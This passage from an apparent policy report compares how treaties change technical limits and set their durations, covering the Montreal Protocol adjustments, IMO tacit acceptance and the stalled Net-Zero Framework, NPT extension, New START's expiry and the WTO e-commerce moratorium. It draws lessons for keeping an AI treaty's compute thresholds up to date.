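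The chemical convention is a closer precedent, since it binds all its members alike. Russia and the United States both joined it and destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention allowed the president to refuse any inspection in the United States that might threaten national security. The negotiators had kept any such veto out of the convention, so a refusal would break the treaty.

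## Changing technical limits by vote in the ozone and shipping treaties

An inspectorate needs up-to-date limits to enforce. Waiting for every government to ratify each new limit could take years, so some environmental treaties let their members change technical limits by vote. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has worked this way since its first revision in 1990. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a similar procedure, but since 2025 its members have failed to use it to introduce a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

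### Adjusting a limit without ratification

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage this layer. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 originally required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties have since got rid of almost all the substances it covers, according to Jehn (2026), an essay on what the treaty can teach climate negotiators.

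They did much of this by "adjustment", a procedure for changing the limits on substances that are already on the protocol's lists. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how it works:

1. Panels of experts assess the science and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
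3. The parties try to reach consensus. If all efforts fail, they can adopt the change by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The change binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them of it.

An adjustment takes effect without ratification, and no government can opt out of it. A government that cannot accept the new limit can leave the protocol, but it has to give a year's notice, so the limit would still bind it for several months. Once it left, the remaining parties would have to stop trading the controlled substances with it.

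The double majority replaced a rule that favoured rich countries. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, and developed countries consumed most of them. The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that the parties dropped this requirement in the same package that created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. Decisions about the fund require the same double majority, so neither donors nor recipients can make them alone.

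The protocol now has 198 parties, of which roughly 150 are developing countries. If every party voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes, including at least 80 or so from developing countries. That is already more than half of them, so the separate majority requirement for developing countries would make no difference. The majority requirement for the other 50 parties would matter, because about 25 developed countries could block an adjustment that all the rest of the world supports. The EU's 27 governments could do it by themselves.

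Adding a substance to the lists requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day, which makes the two easy to compare.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | All parties |
| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | Parties that ratify |
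| Vienna adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | All parties |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | Parties that ratify |

Both sets of adjustments took about eight months to come into force, while both amendments took more than two years, although each amendment needed only 20 ratifications. The Kigali Amendment, which covers a group of gases that warm the climate, had enough ratifications by November 2017, but under its terms it could not come into force before 2019.

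The larger difference is in how many countries are covered. In September 2007, eight years after the parties adopted an amendment in Beijing, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified it. Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify the Kigali Amendment in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026), almost ten years after its adoption. The protocol puts some pressure on countries that haven't ratified by treating them as non-parties for trade in any substance whose controls they haven't accepted.

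### The 2007 deal on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less harm to the ozone layer than CFCs, and manufacturers adopted them as a temporary substitute. By about 2001, HCFC production in China and India was growing much as CFC production once had. Developing countries strongly opposed the first suggestions of a faster phase-out.

Nine governments, including the United States, Brazil and Mauritius, proposed changing the ozone treaty's limits on HCFCs at the September 2007 meeting, so their texts had to be circulated by mid-March. The *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) by IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks, describes five days of negotiation, mostly behind closed doors. The United States wanted to freeze developing countries' HCFCs at the average of their 2008 and 2009 levels. Many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later, which would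 give them a higher ceiling because their use was still rising. They got the later years by accepting larger cuts afterwards.

The parties adopted the deal on 21 September. Developed countries would finish phasing out HCFCs in 2020 instead of 2030, and developing countries in 2030 instead of 2040, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. EFCTC (2007), an industry body, expected the new schedule to take effect before June 2008, about fifteen months after the proposals were due. The schedule would then bind China, the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of a faster phase-out, without any ratification.

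China received a lot in exchange. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* commits the parties to funding that is "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. It also directs the fund to change its rules on factories built after 1995 and calls on the parties to help transfer substitutes on favourable terms.

The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. They did not vote in 2007, and President George W. Bush said a week later that developed and developing nations had "reached consensus". When the parties could not agree in 2003 on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, they called an extra meeting for March 2004.

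How the possibility of a vote affected the bargaining is less clear. With 160 parties at the 2007 meeting, 107 votes would have been enough if everyone had voted, so China could not have blocked the schedule alone. But outvoting China would not have saved the other parties much money, because they would still have had to pay for its cooperation. Under the London Amendment, a developing country can report that it cannot comply because the promised funds or technology have not arrived, and the parties then suspend non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case.

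The voting rule is more likely to have affected Russia. Russia told the meeting that a faster phase-out would be difficult, partly because it could not draw on the fund, but it did not actively oppose the deal. Under a pure consensus rule, it could have held out for compensation. Perhaps it expected to lose a vote, though it may not have cared enough to fight.

### Silence as consent at the IMO

Article 16 of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, sets the thresholds for tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting must adopt a change to one of its annexes. Governments then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for everyone except the objectors, whose ships must still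 follow it in the ports of countries that accepted it.

The tonnage test gives a few small countries unusual influence. Many shipowners register their vessels abroad, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's tonnage. With one or two other countries that have large registers, they could defeat a rule that every other party supports.

The procedure works well for rules that few governments oppose. At the end of April 2026, the IMO's environment committee created a zone in the North-East Atlantic, from Greenland to Portugal, where ships must burn fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur. The zone enters into force on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). Ships then have another year to comply. The committee made almost no progress on the Net-Zero Framework at the same meeting.

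### A majority for delay

The Net-Zero Framework would set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and tighten them over time. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to pay, and the money would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. This charge would be the first global one on greenhouse gas emissions. Shipping produces about 3% of the world total.

In April 2025, states voted 63 to 16 to approve the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework, which sent it to a later meeting for adoption. Before and during that meeting, in October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the framework's charge on shipping emissions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). It also wanted the framework to require explicit acceptance, so that a government's silence would not count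 as acceptance. On the last day, delegates voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi proposal to adjourn for a year, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*, and so did not vote on adopting the framework.

At least 14 of the 63 states that approved the draft in April did not vote against delaying it in October. The adjournment needed a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds, or 71 of 106 votes if the same states had voted. The opponents could therefore probably have defeated the framework outright with about 36 votes. They may have preferred to adjourn because governments worried about American sanctions but unwilling to be seen rejecting a climate measure could vote for more time.

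In the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, a single delegation can easily hold up the meeting. In London, the United States and Saudi Arabia had to assemble a majority, and the threats suggest that this took a lot of effort. Majority voting made obstruction harder, but a state with enough economic power could still manage it.

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework altogether. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers insisted that the framework go ahead only by consensus. Saudi Arabia had won its adjournment five months earlier by a margin of eight votes.

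At the spring meeting, 55 countries spoke for the framework and its carbon price, while 51 wanted to weaken or substantially reopen it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. This reversed the October result, but supporters were still far short of two-thirds. Observers at a closed working group in September thought that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges and rewards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But states can more easily support a measure in a working group than in a recorded vote, and the American threats remained.

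The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the committee used the day to finish its ordinary meeting and again did not vote on the framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because governments that lose a vote still have to enforce the rule on the ships they register. If the framework had been narrowly adopted and most of the 57 states that voted for delay had then formally objected, they would have exceeded the one-third needed to block it.

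The members left with a three-page outline for a new text that is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emission targets with one set that would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly profit from them, instead of paying into a fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Members will discuss the text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice instead.

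The two treaties differ in what happens when talks fail. If the ozone talks had failed in 2007, the old HCFC schedule would have remained in force, and every country would still have had to stop using the chemicals eventually. When the shipping talks fail, ships pay nothing, which is what the opponents want. The shipping framework is also a poor fit for tacit acceptance, a procedure designed for technical changes. Formally it changes an annex, but it also creates a new charge and a new fund. The ozone parties created their fund through an amendment that countries could decline to ratify.

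### Updating a compute threshold

AI treaties with a compute threshold would also have to keep it up to date, probably with more frequent changes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that such thresholds can soon become too loose or too strict, and recommends reviewing them at least once a year. Proposals also differ on the initial threshold, and the outright bans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

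*Taking control* (2023) proposes an international body called MAGIC that would set the threshold and lower it as developers find ways to build more powerful systems with the same amount of computation. If MAGIC's members had to agree unanimously, any one of them could keep an outdated threshold in place. But majority voting might also be too slow if it moved at the pace of the existing treaties. An ozone adjustment takes about fourteen months, with six months' notice before adoption and eight months from adoption to entry into force. A MARPOL change takes about twenty-two months, including six months' notice.

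Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. The requirement would fall by a factor of 3^(14/12), or about 3.6, over fourteen months and by about 7.5 over twenty-two months. A threshold that was right when proposed would be several times too high when it took effect, which is one reason for a separate emergency procedure.

The ozone treaty also had advantages that a voting rule can't supply. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* credits the treaty's ability to update targets as the science changed, but notes that the job was comparatively easy because a limited number of companies used a specific set of chemicals and safer replacements were available. The most advanced AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, which should help. But a company that stopped making CFCs could sell the replacement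 to the same customers, while a developer that gives up a large training run may have nothing comparable to sell.

Measurement is another difficulty, because a majority could vote for a compute limit that nobody can yet check. Each party to the ozone treaty reports its production, imports and exports of every listed chemical, and the treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. FLOP are just as easy to define, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools for metering them on a chip, or proving how much a training run used, are not yet good enough for regulators.

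The ozone parties can use the adjustment procedure to revise the weights as well as the limits. An AI treaty could copy this. If a new technique made each unit of computation more dangerous, members could vote to give each unit more weight without changing the threshold.

Money would be less useful for securing a limit on AI than it was with China in 2007. The Multilateral Fund had received pledges of just over $2 billion by then, enough to influence a refrigerator factory's decisions. The United States and China would give up the most under an AI limit, and neither is likely to accept one for a payment of that kind. A double majority would not reassure the rest of the world much either. If one of the two groups consisted of the countries with the leading developers, and only the United States and China qualified, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

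Drafters could at least choose a default that does not reward delay. A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve, so opponents of a strict limit would only have to keep postponing the vote, as they have in London. The ozone schedules instead list dates on which each limit falls unless the parties decide otherwise. A compute threshold could also fall by a set factor every year unless a majority voted to hold it. If progress in algorithms slowed, the limit would start to cover harmless systems, and developers who wanted it relaxed would have to secure the votes.

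## End dates in nuclear arms treaties

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its limits by vote, but the protocol has no end date. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is very hard to amend, but its terms let a majority of the parties decide after 25 years how much longer it would last.

The NPT treats states unequally. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. These states were giving up more, so they had more reason to ask how long the promise would last.

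### Why 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations in Geneva, and both wanted a permanent treaty. The identical drafts they presented in August 1967 provided for "unlimited duration", according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* by Shaker (1980), an Egyptian diplomat who took part.

Italy objected to unlimited duration that October. Its delegate, Caracciolo, said that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He argued that few treaties outlast the upheavals of a single generation, so a claim to permanence would make this one less credible. He compared unlimited duration to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Italy proposed that the treaty last an agreed number of years, then renew automatically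 for every party that had not given six months' notice.

Switzerland wanted a fixed term for a different reason. It said the non-nuclear states could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. West Germany reportedly wanted a term of five or ten years, and Spain wanted twenty.

Supporters of a permanent treaty worried about what states would do as a fixed-term treaty neared its end. Canada thought such a treaty would be liable to collapse when it expired. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Congress that any deadline would tempt governments to consider acquiring nuclear weapons immediately after it passed.

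In January 1968 the two chairs offered a compromise, which became Article X(2). Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision would require a majority of all the parties, so a state that stayed away or abstained would in effect count against every option. Shaker suggests that the drafters may have picked 25 years because the nuclear age was about that old and they expected at least as much change in the next 25. *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, records that the Australian prime minister still objected to giving up the nuclear option for so long without knowing what the future held.

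Article X(2) does not state what happens if the conference fails to decide. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham (1989), in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, replied that without a decision the treaty would stay in force until a majority agreed otherwise. Gandhi was treating the article as a sunset clause, while Graham read it as closer to a review clause. Graham was a lawyer for the American arms control agency, so he had an interest in the answer, but he had good evidence. Egypt, for example, had accepted the article only on condition that the article could not end the treaty after 25 years.

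Graham also concluded that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension, because that would mean amending the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's board. So in 1995 a majority could decide how long to extend the treaty, but any one of dozens of states could block an amendment.

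### Koremenos's theory of limited terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses the NPT to explain why states limit a treaty's duration. In the model in her paper *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states expect to benefit from cooperating but learn how the gains will be divided only from experience with the agreement. A state that fears being stuck with a bad deal forever may refuse to sign a permanent treaty, or sign and later break it. A limited term caps the possible loss and lets the parties use what they have learned to divide the gains again when it ends. The more uncertain states are at the start, the more likely they are to want a limit.

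Koremenos uses "noise" to mean changes in states' fortunes that have nothing to do with the agreement. Noise makes it harder for states to learn how the agreement is working. The more noise there is, the less a renegotiation is worth, and the weaker the case for a time limit.

Suppose one state gains 11 units a year from a treaty and another loses 1, and neither knows in advance which it will be. Each expects to gain 5 units a year. If the treaty is permanent, the losing state loses 1 unit every year. If it runs for ten years, the losing state loses 10 units and can then demand a better split. But outside events may also randomly raise or lower each state's yearly result. If the standard deviation of these changes is 6 units, a state can tell with about 98% confidence after four years whether it is the winner or the loser. If it is 15 units, reaching the same confidence takes 25 years. If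 the term is shorter than that, the parties would have to renegotiate before they knew what to ask for.

Koremenos extended the argument in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She predicted that states would choose limited terms more often when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were more burdensome. A random sample of agreements from all the major areas of international relations strongly supported these predictions. The result is useful because the sample includes ordinary treaties as well as famous ones, though the test depends on how well an outsider can measure a government's uncertainty.

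A right to withdraw also limits a state's losses, so it is not obvious why a treaty with one would also need an end date. The NPT has always let a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests", but the party must explain those events to the Security Council. Italy argued in 1967 that withdrawal would be a dramatic act that could set off a series of withdrawals, whereas a state could leave quietly at the end of a term. Some newer models include a right to leave but no end date. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one member, when nobody knows at first which one and any member can leave at any time. Its example is the World Trade Organization, where states learn whom the rules favour only as disputes arise.

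Koremenos (2019) goes further and argues that under common conditions a finite term makes a promise credible. A government may doubt that its partners will keep a bad bargain forever but believe that they will keep it for ten years. This is close to Caracciolo's point about the corset. The founders of Intelsat, the satellite organization, likewise started with a temporary agreement.

Koremenos's case study finds that the NPT's parties faced the kind of uncertainty her model describes and chose the solution it predicts. The Italian and Swiss statements support this finding. In 1968 no government knew how valuable civilian nuclear power would become, how many rivals would stay out of the treaty or whether the nuclear powers would disarm. The treaty fits the second half of the model less well. In the model, the parties use what they have learned to divide the gains again, but Article X(2) let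 them revise only the treaty's length. States that felt the treaty had served them badly in its first 25 years had to get their compensation outside its text.

### The options in 1995

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Its president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, described the options in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005), written with Rydell. Some of the options differed mainly in what would happen if the parties later did nothing.

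| Proposal | Proposed by | If the parties do nothing after 25 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Western and Eastern European states, among others | The treaty continues |
| 25-year periods, each renewed unless a majority votes against | Two NPT specialists, George Bunn and Charles Van Doren | The treaty continues |
| 25-year periods, each needing a vote in favour | South Africa, before the conference | The treaty ends |
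| 25 years, followed by another conference | Venezuela | Unclear |

The second plan for 25-year periods would have been much riskier than the first. The parties postponed their 2020 review conference for more than two years because of the COVID-19 pandemic. If the treaty had needed a majority vote in 2020 to stay in force, it might have lapsed because diplomats could not meet. Attendance would have been a problem in normal times too. The treaty has about 190 parties, so a majority of all parties would be 96 votes. Delegates from 130 states came to the 2026 review conference, and nearly three-quarters of those states would have had to vote in favor.

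In 1995 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 178 parties, so an extension needed a majority of 90 votes. In the opening debate, 79 states favoured indefinite extension, 35 of them explicitly without conditions, and three opposed it. Seven Arab states would support it only if every country joined the treaty, by which they chiefly meant Israel.

The parties agreed to vote on 10 May if they had not reached consensus by then. If no proposal won a majority, they would drop the one with the fewest votes and vote again. They could not agree on whether the ballot would be secret. The Western and Eastern European groups wanted an open vote, but the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, wanted a secret one to protect its members from pressure. Thomas Graham, by then on the American delegation, thought the movement could have defeated any option if it had acted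 together. But it had no common plan, and by the time it tried to form one, supporters of indefinite extension had won over many of its members.

Canada meanwhile collected signatures for a proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely, which 111 states eventually sponsored. Indonesia introduced a rival proposal to extend it for rolling 25-year periods, which had 14 sponsors. Mexico also submitted its own text.

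### A bargain and no vote

With 111 public supporters, the nuclear powers could probably have won an open vote, but Dhanapala did not want one. He told the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, that a decision without a vote had to take account of the states that would otherwise be left out. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the conference, estimated that without concessions as many as a third of the parties, or about 60 states, would have refused to accept indefinite extension. They could not have blocked it, but the treaty would have become permanent against the wishes of many members whose restraint it depends on.

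South Africa provided the basis for a deal. It had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, which gave its opinion unusual weight, and its foreign minister announced on 19 April that it now supported indefinite extension in principle. He also proposed a set of principles to measure progress on disarmament. Dhanapala negotiated a package from this and other proposals, which Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, set out in four parts:

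- The parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings before each one. The treaty itself guaranteed only the first review.
- They would aim to finish a nuclear test ban by September 1996, negotiate a ban on producing material for weapons, and make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
- The treaty would continue indefinitely.
- A separate resolution endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored it, mainly to win over the Arab states.

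The extension decision stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely because a majority in favour existed. This wording allowed opponents to accept that the majority existed without endorsing the result.

On 11 May Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected to the first three decisions, and nobody did. The conference then adopted the Middle East resolution in the same way. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that several delegations stated their disagreement only afterwards. Malaysia denied that the extension had "the consensus of the Conference", and Nigeria said it could not support the extension but would not block the majority. The extension was still a consensus decision because neither country had formally objected.

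Malaysia and Nigeria both suggested that a secret or free vote would have gone differently. Canada's proposal had 111 sponsors. If no other state had voted for it, 22 sponsors would have had to change sides in a secret ballot to defeat it. That is possible, given how hard the nuclear powers had lobbied, but some other states would probably have voted for it too.

The parties also disagreed about whether the extension was conditional. Iran called it a "conditional indefinite extension". Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional". This seems legally correct, because the treaty would remain in force even if the nuclear powers broke every promise in the package.

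### What the deadline was worth

The case against indefinite extension is that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage. Malaysia warned that the nuclear powers had received a "carte blanche", and Nigeria expected them to lose the urge to negotiate. The opponents wanted the treaty to continue, but with the nuclear powers having to seek another extension in 2020.

The record of these promises gives this argument some support. Only the test ban treaty had a date, and negotiators finished it on schedule in September 1996, though it has still not taken effect. Talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons have never properly begun, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

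The size of the arsenals, however, suggests that the deadline did not put much pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Malaysia's delegate told the conference that the world's stockpile had grown from about 39,100 warheads in 1970 to about 41,200 in 1995, after 25 years with a deadline. By January 2025 it had fallen to 12,241, according to SIPRI figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), a drop of about 70% in 30 years without a deadline. The end of the Cold War explains most of this drop, which had begun before 1995.

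The threat to let the treaty lapse was never very credible either. If it had lapsed, Nigeria and Malaysia would have faced a world with more nuclear states, which would probably have hurt them more than it hurt the United States. Such a threat can help win side promises from governments that want a broad consensus, as the 1995 bargain shows, but it is much less useful for making them give up weapons they consider vital.

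The case for a permanent treaty rests on the idea that a country can safely do without nuclear weapons if it believes its neighbours will too. If the treaty might end on a known date, each country has a reason to prepare for its expiry and can see the others preparing. Graham made this argument in 1989, and critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar one about its expiring limits. France said in 1995 that permanence would also give states the confidence to trade in civilian nuclear technology.

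End dates suit some rules better than others. A subsidy or a training programme can lapse for a year without much harm, so an end date can make its supporters show that it works, with little risk. A ban on something dangerous is harder to interrupt safely. If a limit on training AI models had a fixed end, a developer could buy chips and prepare a forbidden run while the limit was in force, then start the run when it expired. But governments today know no more about who will gain from an AI treaty than their predecessors knew about nuclear energy in 1968, and Koremenos's model implies that some of them will refuse to sign a permanent one. Drafters could reduce this conflict by making the ban permanent and giving an end date only to the parts that divide its burdens and benefits, such as each country's share of a budget or a computing quota.

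### Three failed reviews

Supporters of the 1995 package expected the reviews to partly replace the deadline. A Canadian ambassador called the package "permanence with accountability". At first the reviews produced results on paper, with the parties agreeing on 13 steps toward disarmament in 2000 and a further set of disarmament actions in 2010. The parties have not agreed on a substantive outcome since.

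| Conference | Why the parties did not reach consensus |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States rejected a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | The United States and Iran disagreed about a paragraph on Iran |

The 2026 conference lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May. The United States insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and complained that a later draft had dropped a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Despite their disagreements, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

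The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the delegates. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Viet could have done so and forced the objectors to block it in public. He said he wanted to stay neutral. As a result, the conference failed without a formal objection, and no government had to take the blame. By then Viet had cut so much from the draft that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether it passed.

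In 1995 the non-nuclear states could have chosen a shorter extension by majority vote, with 90 of them in favor. They gave up this power in return for reviews that work by consensus, in which any nuclear power can block criticism of itself. They might have kept more leverage if the package had let a majority of the parties adopt each review's findings, as a majority of the IAEA's board can adopt a finding against Iran. The nuclear powers would have resisted this, but in April 1995 they still lacked enough votes for the extension they wanted.

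Some play down the failures, arguing that the treaty works from day to day without an agreed outcome, but Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty gets its strength from its members' continued political investment, and that this investment is shrinking. The damage is hard to see so far because no state has left since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But governments that have lost faith in the treaty could stay in it for years while preparing to leave. The next review is due in 2031.

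### New START and the INF Treaty

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years. The two governments could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported.

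Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump first called this a good idea, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, but his government never formally replied. He wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller.

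Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official, Thomas DiNanno, who indicated that New START could not legally have been extended again. He added that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Because the negotiators had allowed only one extension, the United States and Russia needed a new agreement by 2026 to keep limits in place. Such a deadline puts useful pressure on governments that both want a successor. The previous treaty, START I, expired in December 2009 while the two sides were still negotiating, and they signed New START four months later. In 2026 they did not both want the same successor, so the limits ended when the treaty expired.

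Nothing has replaced New START. The two governments agreed in February that talks were needed and restored a military channel suspended in 2021. In late September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The British think tank BASIC points out that the lapse has also made the NPT's promise of disarmament less convincing. At the NPT review in May, a call for the two countries to negotiate a successor was among the passages dropped from the draft.

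An unlimited term might not have saved New START. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. The website If Anyone Builds It, which hosts a draft treaty on superintelligence, uses this history to show that an unlimited treaty can still end when a party leaves.

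| | New START | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | February 2011 | June 1988 |
| Term | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Unlimited |
| How it ended | Expired in February 2026 | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| Years in force | 15 | 31 |

The INF Treaty lasted twice as long as New START, but two treaties are weak evidence, and the two countries got on better in the 1990s than in the 2010s. The treaties differed more clearly in what a government had to do to end them. To leave the INF Treaty, the United States had to give six months' notice and say which events had jeopardized its supreme interests. To end New START, either government only had to decline to replace it. Ending New START would have been harder if it had been permanent, because Washington had not accused Moscow of exceeding the treaty's numerical limits. But Trump had called New START a "bad deal"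 and had already taken the United States out of the INF Treaty, so he might have withdrawn from New START as well.

Negotiators who want a date to force new talks have a safer option than letting the treaty expire. The treaty could require talks to begin two years before the date and keep the old limits in force until a successor replaces them. A government that disliked the limits would then have little reason to hurry the talks, but it would have to withdraw openly to escape the limits.

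## Who must act when a rule expires, in digital trade and the Iran nuclear deal

An end date has the effect it had on New START only if the rule lapses by default. In March 2026 a ban on taxing digital imports lapsed in the same way because the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not all agree to renew it. A single objector could therefore end the ban. Six months earlier, UN sanctions on Iran had come back into force because the Security Council did not vote to keep them lifted. Any permanent member of the Council could bring them back on its own.

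### A ban that needed everyone's consent

In May 1998, WTO ministers declared that they would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". The promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, cost governments little at a time when people bought few products online. It was temporary, and each renewal ran until the next ministerial conference, usually about two years later.

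The WTO works by consensus, so any member could end the moratorium by objecting to its renewal. The WTO's *Article IX* does provide for a decision by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote per member, when members cannot reach consensus. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) confirms that this option still formally exists, but members almost never use it.

The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other subjects, so news reports that called the 2026 lapse the first were wrong. South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) notes that no member introduced duties during the two earlier lapses, which lasted nearly three years in all.

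Even a popular rule is hard to sustain through many renewals of this kind. Members renewed the moratorium 11 times in 27 years (Ambey 2026, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*). If each renewal had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of all 11 succeeding would be only 57%. Renewing every five years would have required about five renewals over the same period, raising the chance to 77%.

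### What India, Indonesia and South Africa asked for

India and South Africa wanted the freedom to charge duties. Their joint submission to the WTO, *The E-Commerce Moratorium* (2020), argued that successful economies had used tariffs to protect young industries, and that the moratorium would deny this option to countries trying to build digital industries. India gave its own experience as a warning. In 2000 its producers met almost 60% of domestic demand for computers and electronics, but by 2015, after India had removed tariffs on many of these goods, their share had fallen to about 30%. Other things changed in those 15 years, so the tariff cuts may explain only part of the fall.

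They also wanted the revenue. A 2019 UN study estimated that developing countries could lose $10 billion a year in duties on products such as films, software and video games. The estimate used the highest tariffs each country's WTO commitments allow, which are often well above what governments actually charge. A study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that governments could largely make up the loss by charging value added tax on imported digital services, according to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026).

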